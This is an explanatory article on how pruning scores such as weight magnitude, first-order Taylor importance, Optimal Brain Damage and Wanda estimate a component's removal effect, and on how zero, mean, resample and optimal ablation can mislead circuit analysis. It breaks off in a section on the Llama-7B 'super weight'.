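# Why weight magnitude and first-order Taylor scores can miss important parts of a neural network

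## Pruning and the scores that decide what to remove

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, the kind of program used in modern image recognition and language models. Engineers prune to save memory, energy and time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion learned numbers that take up about 350 gigabytes (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*), and few devices can hold that much. Researchers also prune networks to understand them, since smaller networks are easier to explain.

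Pruning requires choosing which parts of a network to remove. The usual method is to give each part a score that estimates how much worse the network would do without it, then remove the parts with the lowest scores. The scores in common use take little compute because they ignore some of the effects of removing a part, so a part can score low even though the network depends on it.

### Weights, activations and gradients

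A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of several incoming numbers by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which feeds into neurons in the next layer.

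Pruning can also remove two larger units, filters and attention heads. In image networks, a filter is a small set of weights that slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, layers of ordinary neurons alternate with layers of attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes a weighted average of information from other positions, with a weighting that depends on the text. BERT, an early transformer, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A component is any part that one can remove on its own, such as a weight, a neuron, a head or a layer.

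Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each slope is valid only near the weight's current value. Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives for every pair of weights.

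### The cost of testing by removal

Someone pruning a network wants to know each component's removal effect, the change in loss when that component is removed. The direct way to measure it is ablation, which means setting the component to zero, running the network on some data and comparing the loss with that of the intact network. Mozer and Smolensky calculated in *Skeletonization* (1988) that testing n units this way on p examples takes n times p runs of the network.

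Removing components one at a time and measuring the damage from each is practical when there are few of them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this for attention heads in a translation model and in BERT. The method is impractical for single weights, since testing every weight of GPT-3 on only 100 examples would take 17.5 trillion runs.

Testing the removal of each component separately shows only what happens when the others stay in place. The best set to remove together might be quite different from the set these tests suggest, and finding it exactly requires trying every subset. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) pruned VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps and therefore 2 to the power 4,224 subsets, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They instead used the one-at-a-time measurement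 as their standard of truth and named it the "oracle". They still judged that it took too much computation for regular use, because every remaining component must be evaluated again after each removal.

### One expansion, several scores

The cheap scores all come from a Taylor expansion, which predicts the value of a function some distance away from its slope, its curvature and further derivatives at the starting point. Write w for a weight, g for the slope of the loss at its present value and h for the curvature there. Removing the weight takes it from w to zero, a change of −w. The loss then changes by

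−g·w + ½·h·w² + cross terms + higher-order terms

The first term gives the change in loss if the loss were linear, and the second corrects for its curvature. When two weights change together, there is also a cross term. Removing weights 1 and 2 adds h₁₂·w₁·w₂, where h₁₂ is the Hessian entry that measures how much changing one weight alters the slope of the loss with respect to the other. The higher-order terms account for changes in the curvature as the weights go to zero.

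The first-order Taylor score, |g·w|, keeps only the first term and ignores its sign. Backpropagation computes g for every weight at once, so the score takes about as much computation as a training step. Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy when they treated a large predicted change in the loss, in either direction, as a sign of importance. They did this even though a negative value of −g·w means the loss is predicted to fall when the weight is removed, which seems like a reason to remove it.

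The gradient norm, which is the size of g alone, is easy to confuse with the Taylor score |g·w|. A steep slope on a tiny weight gives a high gradient norm but may give a low |g·w|. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of score for the same language models. They use |g·w| to decide what to prune and an average of g² as a second way to rank the same components.

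In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, threw away the first term and kept the second. They assumed that training had run until the loss reached a minimum, where the slope is zero. (Whether that is true of real networks is a matter of dispute.) They also assumed that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the separate effects, which disposes of the cross terms, and that the loss is close to quadratic, which disposes of the rest. What remains is

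½·h·w²

At a minimum of the loss, the curvature h cannot be negative, so this score never predicts that a removal will lower the loss. Le Cun and colleagues had a way to compute the curvatures with about as much computation as the gradient requires. Molchanov and colleagues needed 30 times as long to compute this score as the first-order one, though they said a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

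The magnitude score, |w|, also follows from the expansion if the slope is zero and every weight has the same curvature h, because ½·h·w² then ranks the weights exactly as |w| does. If the curvatures differ, the two rankings can differ. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a predicted removal effect of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a predicted removal effect of 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, even though its predicted effect is five times as large.

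Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, identified this hidden assumption of equal curvature in 1992 and proposed a method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, that does without it. They also brought the cross terms back. Their method removes one weight and at the same time moves all the others to wherever they best make up for the loss. Minimising the quadratic part of the expansion under the condition that the chosen weight ends at zero gives the score

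w² / (2k)

where k is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. The same calculation yields the adjustments to the surviving weights. When the Hessian has no cross terms, k is 1/h and the score shrinks back to that of Optimal Brain Damage.

Suppose a network at a minimum has two weights, both equal to 1, each with a curvature of 1 and with a Hessian entry of 0.9 between them. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5, so it predicts that removing both will raise the loss by 1. The loss actually rises by 1.9, because the cross term adds 0.9. If only one weight is removed and the other is adjusted to its best value, 1.9, the loss rises by just 0.095. The removed weight was nearly redundant, provided that the other could be adjusted to compensate. Neither |w| nor ½·h·w² can show this, because neither includes the cross term.

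Second-order scores rely on the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Le Cun and colleagues called theirs enormous at 6.5 million entries, for a network with about 2,600 parameters. The Hessian of a language model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries.

### Scoring whole neurons and heads

Setting scattered weights to zero makes a network easier to compress but often no faster, because ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Removing entire units shortens the calculation on any hardware. When Michel and colleagues removed half of BERT's attention heads, the model ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches of text. Pruning methods therefore need a way to score groups of weights.

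A unit's magnitude score can be an average over its weights. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) uses the mean of their absolute values, while Molchanov and colleagues used the mean of their squares.

The first-order version is easiest to see with a gate, an idea that goes back to Mozer and Smolensky. The gate is a number α that multiplies the unit's output. α is normally 1, which leaves the output unchanged, and removing the unit means changing it to 0. To first order, this changes the loss by minus the slope of the loss with respect to α, measured at α = 1. By the chain rule, that slope is the unit's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over all the numbers the unit outputs. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the gates in the network, without changing any of them.

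Michel and colleagues score heads this way. They take the absolute value for each input before averaging, which they found crucial. If they averaged first, a head that lowers the loss on some inputs and raises it on others could score near zero.

A similar cancellation can happen among the weights inside a unit. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to score a unit from the products g·w of its weights. The first adds the products and then squares the total, which the paper shows is equivalent to scoring a gate on the unit. The second squares each product before adding. Salim and colleagues follow the second pattern, but use absolute values instead of squares. For a unit with two weights whose products are 3 and −3, the gate score is 0 and the sum of absolute values is 6. Both kinds of score are called Taylor importance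 in the literature, even though one can rank a unit first for removal when the other would keep it.

### From 1988 to 2026

In *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* (1988), Hanson and Pratt added penalties to the loss that pushed weights towards zero during training. They then tested the remaining hidden units by removing each in turn. This is exact ablation, which was feasible on their networks of ten hidden units. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that important weights are large ones to Hanson and Pratt's paper, but that paper contains no ranking by size.

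In the same year, Mozer and Smolensky argued against using weight size to decide what to remove. They trained a network with four inputs, of which only input A was needed for a perfect answer, while B and C were merely correlated with the answer. The learned weights reflected these correlations, at 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C. Removing A had a large measured effect, while removing any other input had almost none, and the gate score also singled out A.

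Le Cun and colleagues tested pruning on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights by ½·h·w² raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude. The formula also predicted the size of the rise well until they had deleted about 800 of the 2,578 free parameters, roughly 30%. After that, the predictions no longer matched the measurements, which they attributed to the missing cross terms and, once they began deleting larger weights, to the missing higher-order terms. Hassibi and Stork also argued against magnitude, writing that "small weights can be necessary for low error". Their method, with some retraining, cut a network that learned to pronounce English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its error on new data fell.

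Researchers still returned to pruning by weight size, because networks had become too large for methods that use the Hessian. In 2015 Han and colleagues, in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold and retrained the rest. This cut AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Retraining accounted for much of this result, since it can adjust the remaining weights to make up for bad pruning choices, but it can be slow. Molchanov and colleagues noted that it might take at least three times as long as the original training. They designed their 2016 first-order score for whole feature maps and for networks adapted to a narrower task. Their squared version, from 2019, extended the approach to networks with connections that skip layers.

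For large language models, even retraining often takes too much compute, so researchers have turned to scores that need only calibration data, a small sample of inputs (*Scalpel and Brush*, 2026). Two popular ones, SparseGPT and Wanda, are related to the second-order methods. According to *Less is MoE* (2026), they replace the Hessian of the whole network with statistics of the inputs to one layer at a time. Wanda's score is the magnitude of a weight times the norm of the activations that reach it.

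Researchers still use the plain versions too. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, apply the gate score to Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path for the car. They compute the score from 100 driving clips, once for the loss on the written reasoning and once for the loss on the path. Salim and colleagues prune Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights with |g·w|, using only 32 examples from each dataset. They drop the second-order terms because computing the full Hessian is infeasible at that scale. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) prunes by |w| alone, removing weights gradually during training.

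### What the scores take for granted

Each shortcut through the expansion is safe only under some condition, and the conditions differ from score to score.

- Size tracks effect. Magnitude pruning depends on this entirely. It requires that a small weight sit where the loss is no more sensitive than elsewhere.
- A straight line is good enough. The first-order score takes a slope that is valid for tiny changes and extends it all the way to zero, which for a large weight or a whole attention head is a long way. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon assume a parabola instead, which is a weaker assumption but still an assumption.
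- Effects add up. Anyone who scores all components once and then deletes the lowest third is relying on this. Optimal Brain Surgeon gets around part of the problem by adjusting the surviving weights after every deletion.
- The sample represents the use. Slopes, curvatures and activations are all averages over some set of inputs, and so is a removal effect that someone has measured exactly. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, give a toy example: a neuron that detects whiskers may matter a great deal for recognising cats and hardly at all for anything else, so that its average score over many kinds of picture comes out low.

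## What it means for a component to matter

The cheap scores all try to predict the removal effect, so calling a score wrong requires an exact definition of that effect. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as a difference between two measurements:

Δ = P(network without A) − P(network)

A is the component, and P is how badly the network does on average over a chosen set of inputs. Running the network "without A" requires choosing a value to replace A's output, because later parts of the network take that output as an input. Δ depends on the replacement value, on which other components are missing at the same time, and on the measure of performance used in P.

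### What goes in the component's place

Removing a single weight nearly always means setting it to zero, as pruning does. For the output of a neuron or an attention head, researchers use several replacements:

- Zero ablation puts zero in its place on every input.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a sample of inputs.
- Activation patching uses the component's output on a different input. When the researcher draws that input at random, the usual name is resample ablation.

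Patching can answer narrower questions than the other two. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component may spoil the answer because the component handles English, facts about places, or the Colosseum. Replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and little else, so patching a component that only handles English has no effect.

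The choice of replacement also affects how components rank. Li and Janson measured Δ for each attention head and each block of ordinary neurons in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before naming the one who receives a gift from the other. If Mary is the giver, the model completes the sentence with "John". They compared each method's ranking with the ranking from patching from the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

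The first-order Taylor score also depends on a replacement value. If a is the activation, r is its replacement and g is the slope of the loss with respect to a, the linear estimate of the change in loss is g·(r − a). Setting r to zero gives −g·a, so the usual score estimates the effect of zero ablation. Attribution patching uses the same formula, but r is the activation on another input.

### What counts as harm

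P can compare the network's outputs with the correct answers or with the intact network's outputs. Li and Janson compare them with the intact network's outputs, so any change counts as harm, even one that improves the answers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some attention heads consistently make a model worse at a task, so removing one of these heads lowers the loss on the correct answers.

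Accuracy is a coarse measure of the harm done by removing a component. Many components usually contribute to an answer, and removing one may weaken the right answer without letting another overtake it, which leaves accuracy unchanged. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word and then converts the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that changes in probability can also mislead, because a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer to measure the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one.

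Removing a component can also hurt one behaviour because it hurts the network in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. They used six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. Zeroing a task's circuit usually hurt more than zeroing an equal number of random components of the same types, so the circuits did matter. But when they built circuits from whole heads and blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. With a second way of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

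### Necessary and sufficient

Removing a set of components tests whether the network needs them. The reverse experiment keeps the set, replaces everything else, and tests whether the set can do the task without help. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score this as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is performance on the task, M is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit at its mean, and ∅ is the network with everything at its mean. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full network.

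A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a unit that fires only if both of its inputs, A and B, are right. Corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone in a run where both are wrong does not recover it. If the unit instead fires when at least one input is right, restoring either input recovers the behaviour, but each has a removal effect of zero because the other input is still right.

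The choice of replacement values for removed components affects tests of sufficiency far more than tests of necessity. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced the components behind individual predictions of a 12-layer language model. Replacing these components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for values from other inputs. Keeping only these components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced the rest, but in only 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. Oskin attributes this to the other components, much of whose output pushes against the predicted word. Zeroing them removes this opposition. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports circuits that work when the rest of the network takes values from another prompt. On one task, two of these circuits scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a third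 scored 0.92.

### Four quantities compared

Li and Janson object to using gradients to measure importance because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, whereas ablation removes the component completely. The table gives invented numbers for four weights.

| Weight | Magnitude | Gradient norm | First-order Taylor score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exactly zero, on a steep slope | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
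| B: feeds a neuron that is never active | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: small, on a steep and straight slope | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| D: at a minimum of the loss, with curvature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Weight A is already zero, so removing it does nothing. Its gradient norm is high because moving it away from zero would change the loss. Such weights occur in the networks that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, but they still compute gradients for the zeroed weights, any of which can grow back. The gradient norm is useful for deciding which weights to bring back, but not which ones to remove.

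Weight B is the largest of the four but has no effect. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on to later layers (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). We assume in this row that the neuron also stays off without B. If B were a large negative weight that kept the neuron off, removing it could switch the neuron on, even though the slope would still be zero.

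Weight C matters most, but magnitude pruning would remove it before B and D. The Taylor score is exact for C because the loss is linear in C. It fails for D, where the slope is zero and the whole effect of removing the weight comes from curvature (½ · 2 · 1² = 1), so it gives D the same score as A and B.

### When ablation itself misleads

The table's last column, the measured effect of removal, is the standard for judging the other three, but it can mislead too. Suppose a neuron's output is always either 10 or 12, depending on the input. Setting it to zero deletes the difference between 10 and 12, which is all the information the neuron carried. It also passes later layers a value that never occurred in training, which may do much more damage than losing the information. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing also includes replacements that make the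 network treat one input as another.

An engineer who prunes the neuron will run the network with a zero in its place, so both kinds of damage will affect the pruned network unless retraining repairs them. But for a researcher who wants to know what the neuron does, spoofing is a measurement error.

Chan and colleagues argued in 2022 that replacing activations with zeros or averages moves them too far from values that can occur (recounted in Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). Patching uses values that did occur, but it can combine them in new ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the joint outputs of two neurons fill a disc, taking one neuron's output from one input and the other's from a second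 input can give a point 1.41 radii from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use, because the network can then give the expected answer through those pathways instead of its usual ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not alter the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen then trained a search to find a change in activations that would flip a pronoun from "he" to "she" or back. With the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful changes worked mainly through the planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on neurons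 outside their normal range, but the figure reached about 30% for one restricted search on a grammar task in an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Checking for out-of-range neurons often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are encouraging but don't rule the problem out.

### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

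Searches for small circuits carry a similar risk, because they involve trying many interventions and keeping whichever give the right answer. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, hoping that sparse networks would be easier to understand. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when every other node (a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes) was fixed at its mean activation. These circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits found in ordinary networks of equal ability. One of them, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Since deleting the circuits also ruined performance, Gao and colleagues called them necessary and sufficient.

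Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small models trained on children's stories. The circuits again came out small and readable, but several checks suggested that they did not show how the original model worked:

- Drori made up a nonsense task in which the sentence had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10.
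- Some nodes changed jobs. One separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.
- In another task, the pronoun had to match the first of two names, and the search saw only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. The original model was also right 81% of the time when the genders matched. Many of the circuits from 100 repeated searches failed on those sentences, because they simply chose the gender opposite to the second name.

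Drori replaced the missing nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used means, so the results don't transfer directly. Drori switched because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that using means might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun. Zeros do not always give smaller circuits. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that replacing components with zeros was so aggressive that more of them had to be kept.

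Gao and colleagues conceded that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but argued that pushing a network into unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than help it. This argument is plausible when someone picks a set of nodes without looking at the loss. It is weaker when a search tries many sets and keeps the best, because the search will find the exceptions where an unnatural state helps performance.

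A commenter on Drori's post explained how such exceptions arise. Suppose three components add 4, −4 and 3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 3. Removing the first two together leaves the total at 3, so the third looks sufficient and the others look irrelevant. But removing only the first drops the total to −1. In a large network, a search can find removals whose effects cancel to produce the required answer.

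The commenter proposes removing random subsets of the components outside the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset, instead of removing them all at once. The circuit passes only if the output is preserved. In the example, the third component fails this test when the first is removed but the second is not.

Bushnaq and colleagues build this test into a method that splits a network's weight matrices into sums of simpler pieces. For each input, they estimate every piece's importance from 0 to 1. They may then multiply a piece of importance 0 by any factor between 0 and 1, but must leave a piece of importance 1 whole. In a language model with 67 million weights, about 205 of some 10,000 active pieces mattered at any one position in a text. Random partial removal raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the original model's loss after 27% of its training. Adversarial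 removal did much more damage. The divergence between the model's output probabilities and the original ones was 0.83 after the adversary had optimised for 20 steps, and 25 after 160 steps.

It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, and the commenter warned that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

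### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's remedy is to measure how well the network could do without the component by replacing its output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement is equivalent to averaging over many constants, and the best constant is at least as good as the average. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing.

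Most of the damage in their GPT-2 experiment was of this kind. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking closest to the one from patching with other names, with a correlation of 0.91.

Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, because even the best constant may mislead later layers a little. It also takes more computation than the older methods, because each component needs its own optimisation and the best constant changes when other components are missing. Li and Janson consider it intractable to find new constants for every candidate in a step-by-step circuit search. Fitting thousands of constants also gives a search more ways to make a small circuit look sufficient, even though a constant cannot carry information about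 the input.

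## Why the size of a weight does not determine its effect

Magnitude is the easiest score to compute, because it requires neither data nor running the network. Two arguments support using it, but both hold only under conditions that trained networks often don't meet.

### The case for magnitude

A weight multiplies its input, so removing a weight w that receives the input x changes the neuron's sum by w·x. If all the inputs are about equally large, removing the smallest weight changes the sum least. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that small weights matter least "other things being equal", and they thought it reasonable to start by deleting them. In their digit-reading network, deleting weights at random did so much more damage than deleting the small ones that they could not draw the two curves on the same scale.

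The other argument comes from training. Engineers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The gradient pushes useful weights back up, while useless ones drift towards zero. A common form, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty of ½·λ·w² to the loss for every weight, where λ is a small constant such as 0.001. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the two slopes cancel, so the slope of the loss alone is g = −λ·w. Putting this into the Taylor expansion, without the cross terms and higher-order terms, gives a removal effect of

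λ·w² + ½·h·w²

The first part ranks the weights exactly as magnitude does, so the first-order Taylor score and the magnitude score give the same ranking in a network that has fully converged under L2 regularisation. The second part gives this ranking only if the curvature h is the same for every weight. Because λ is so small, differences in h can easily determine the overall ranking.

### Unequal curvature

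Removing a small weight can increase the loss more than removing a large one if the loss has higher curvature with respect to the small weight. The increase is approximately ½·h·w², where h is the curvature and w is the weight. For example, this is 0.02 for a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01, and 0.05 for a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10.

The procedure that Le Cun and colleagues used to compute curvatures also explains why they differ. On a single example, the curvature for a weight is

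h = x²·s

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies and s is the curvature of the loss with respect to the neuron's whole sum. Suppose that both weights in the example feed the same neuron and that s is 1. Their inputs are then 0.1 and about 3.2, so the large weight contributes 0.2 to the sum and the small one contributes 0.32. The value of s depends on everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. The effect of a weight thus depends on what reaches it and on what happens afterwards, and |w| contains neither.

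Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the problem on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They used magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon to choose one weight for removal, and each method chose a different weight. The smallest weight led into the output neuron, and after its removal no amount of retraining brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Damage also chose a wrong weight, because it ignores cross terms, which were large in this network. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice left a network that could still compute XOR. When they trained the network from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

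A network with nine weights has few it can lose, so this is a hard test. Retraining can repair bad choices in larger networks, as it did in AlexNet, but Hassibi and Stork thought it "wishful thinking" to count on this after many wrong deletions. They also had some evidence that weight decay leaves unnecessary weights in a network. Networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay on three small logic problems had 58, 39 and 39 weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon reached the same accuracy with 14, 15 and 4.

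### The same network at a different scale

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a simple model with two inputs, whose weights are 10 and 0.1. If the second input is converted from metres to kilometres, its values become 1,000 times smaller, so its weight must grow from 0.1 to 100 to give the same predictions. Magnitude pruning would now remove the first weight instead of the second, although the model's predictions have not changed.

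Hidden neurons have no natural units. With a ReLU, dividing a neuron's sum by 100 divides its output by 100. So if all the weights into a ReLU neuron and its bias (a constant added to the sum) are divided by 100, and all the weights out of it are multiplied by 100, the network's outputs stay the same for every input. The table shows this for a neuron with one weight in, one weight out and no bias, using invented numbers.

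| Weight | Scale | Size | Gradient | Gradient × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | original | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Incoming | rescaled | 0.005 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Outgoing | original | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Outgoing | rescaled | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Removing either weight eliminates the neuron's contribution to the output, so both removals have the same effect at either scale. The first-order Taylor score is also the same for both weights at either scale. Magnitude scores the incoming weight higher than the outgoing weight at the original scale, but 4,000 times lower after the rescaling. The gradient alone is just as arbitrary, because it becomes 100 times larger when a weight becomes 100 times smaller. The curvature h becomes 10,000 times larger, so ½·h·w² also stays the same.

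The two Taylor scores in the table agree because of a general result. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves that the sum of g·w over all the weights into a ReLU neuron, including its bias, equals the sum of g·w over all the weights out of it.

Nobody rescales a network at random before pruning it, so in practice the reliability of magnitude pruning depends on whether training leaves the weights at a sensible scale. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) tests this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 12 million weights. It compares magnitude with path-magnitude, a score that rescaling cannot change. To compute a weight's path-magnitude, one multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from input to output that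 passes through that weight, then adds up the products. In the experiment, the trained network was pruned, the surviving weights were reset to their values from early in training, and the network was retrained. For pruning rates between 10% and 80%, the two scores led to the same accuracy. But when the network was randomly rescaled before 40% of its weights were removed, magnitude pruning lost a great deal of accuracy, and path-magnitude pruning lost none.

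So magnitude worked on this network as training had left it, and Tanaka and colleagues offer an explanation. If training takes very small gradient steps, the square of each weight changes at a rate proportional to −g·w. Since g·w has the same total on both sides of a neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights and the sum of the squared outgoing weights change by the same amount. The difference between the two sums therefore stays constant and matters less as the weights grow. Weight decay also evens out the two sides, because among pairs of weights with the same product, the pair with equal sizes has the smallest penalty.

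This defence applies only after training. In an untrained network, the weights come from random initialization, which usually gives wider layers smaller weights. Tanaka and colleagues found that magnitude pruning then empties the widest layers first, and a network with an empty layer cannot learn. Scores based on g·w can also empty the largest layer if heavy pruning is done in a single step. In a simple network, these scores add up to about the same total in every layer, so the average weight in the largest layer gets the lowest score. Alternating between training and pruning avoids this, because a layer's average score rises as the layer shrinks.

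Many different settings of a ReLU network's weights produce the same function, so researchers can choose the scale of the weights. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) picks a rescaling to improve how the network learns.

### Wanda: multiplying by the input

A weight's input matters much more in large language models. Once a model reaches about 6 billion parameters, a few of its internal activations become roughly 100 times larger than the rest. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that magnitude pruning fails under these conditions. If a weight of 0.1 receives an input of 50 and a weight of 1 receives an input of 1, the small weight contributes 5 to the neuron's sum and the large one only 1.

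Their method, Wanda, scores a weight as

|w|·‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs to that weight, over all the words and word fragments in the calibration data. They used 128 passages of web text. The score has an exact meaning. If only this weight is removed, the neuron's output changes by w·x at each position, and the squares of these changes add up to the square of the Wanda score. It is therefore a form of Optimal Brain Damage in which the loss measures only how far the output of one layer moves.

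Wanda also compares each weight only with the other weights into the same neuron, and removes the same share from every neuron. The formula h = x²·s suggests why this might help. The factor s, which covers everything downstream, is roughly the same for all the weights into one neuron, so leaving it out has little effect on their ranking. With this grouping, the rescaling described above also doesn't change the ranking. Dividing all of a neuron's incoming weights by 100 leaves their order unchanged. Each outgoing weight becomes 100 times larger, but its input becomes 100 times smaller, so its score stays the same.

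This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within each neuron also improved plain magnitude pruning of language models but did not help with image classifiers.

They removed half the weights in the main layers of several LLaMA models, without any retraining, and measured average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
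| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.6% | 47.6% | 59.3% |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.4% | 53.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

Magnitude pruning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points, while Wanda lowered it by 3. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the surviving weights, did about as well as Wanda, scoring 54.9% on the smallest model and 66.3% on the largest. Since Wanda uses no gradients and leaves the surviving weights unchanged, nearly all of its advantage over magnitude pruning must come from accounting for input size and grouping weights by neuron. Wanda still ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output, so it treats two neurons with the same inputs the same way even if the rest of the network relies on only one of them.

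### The super weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero leaves the model unable to write sensible text. They compared this with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one.

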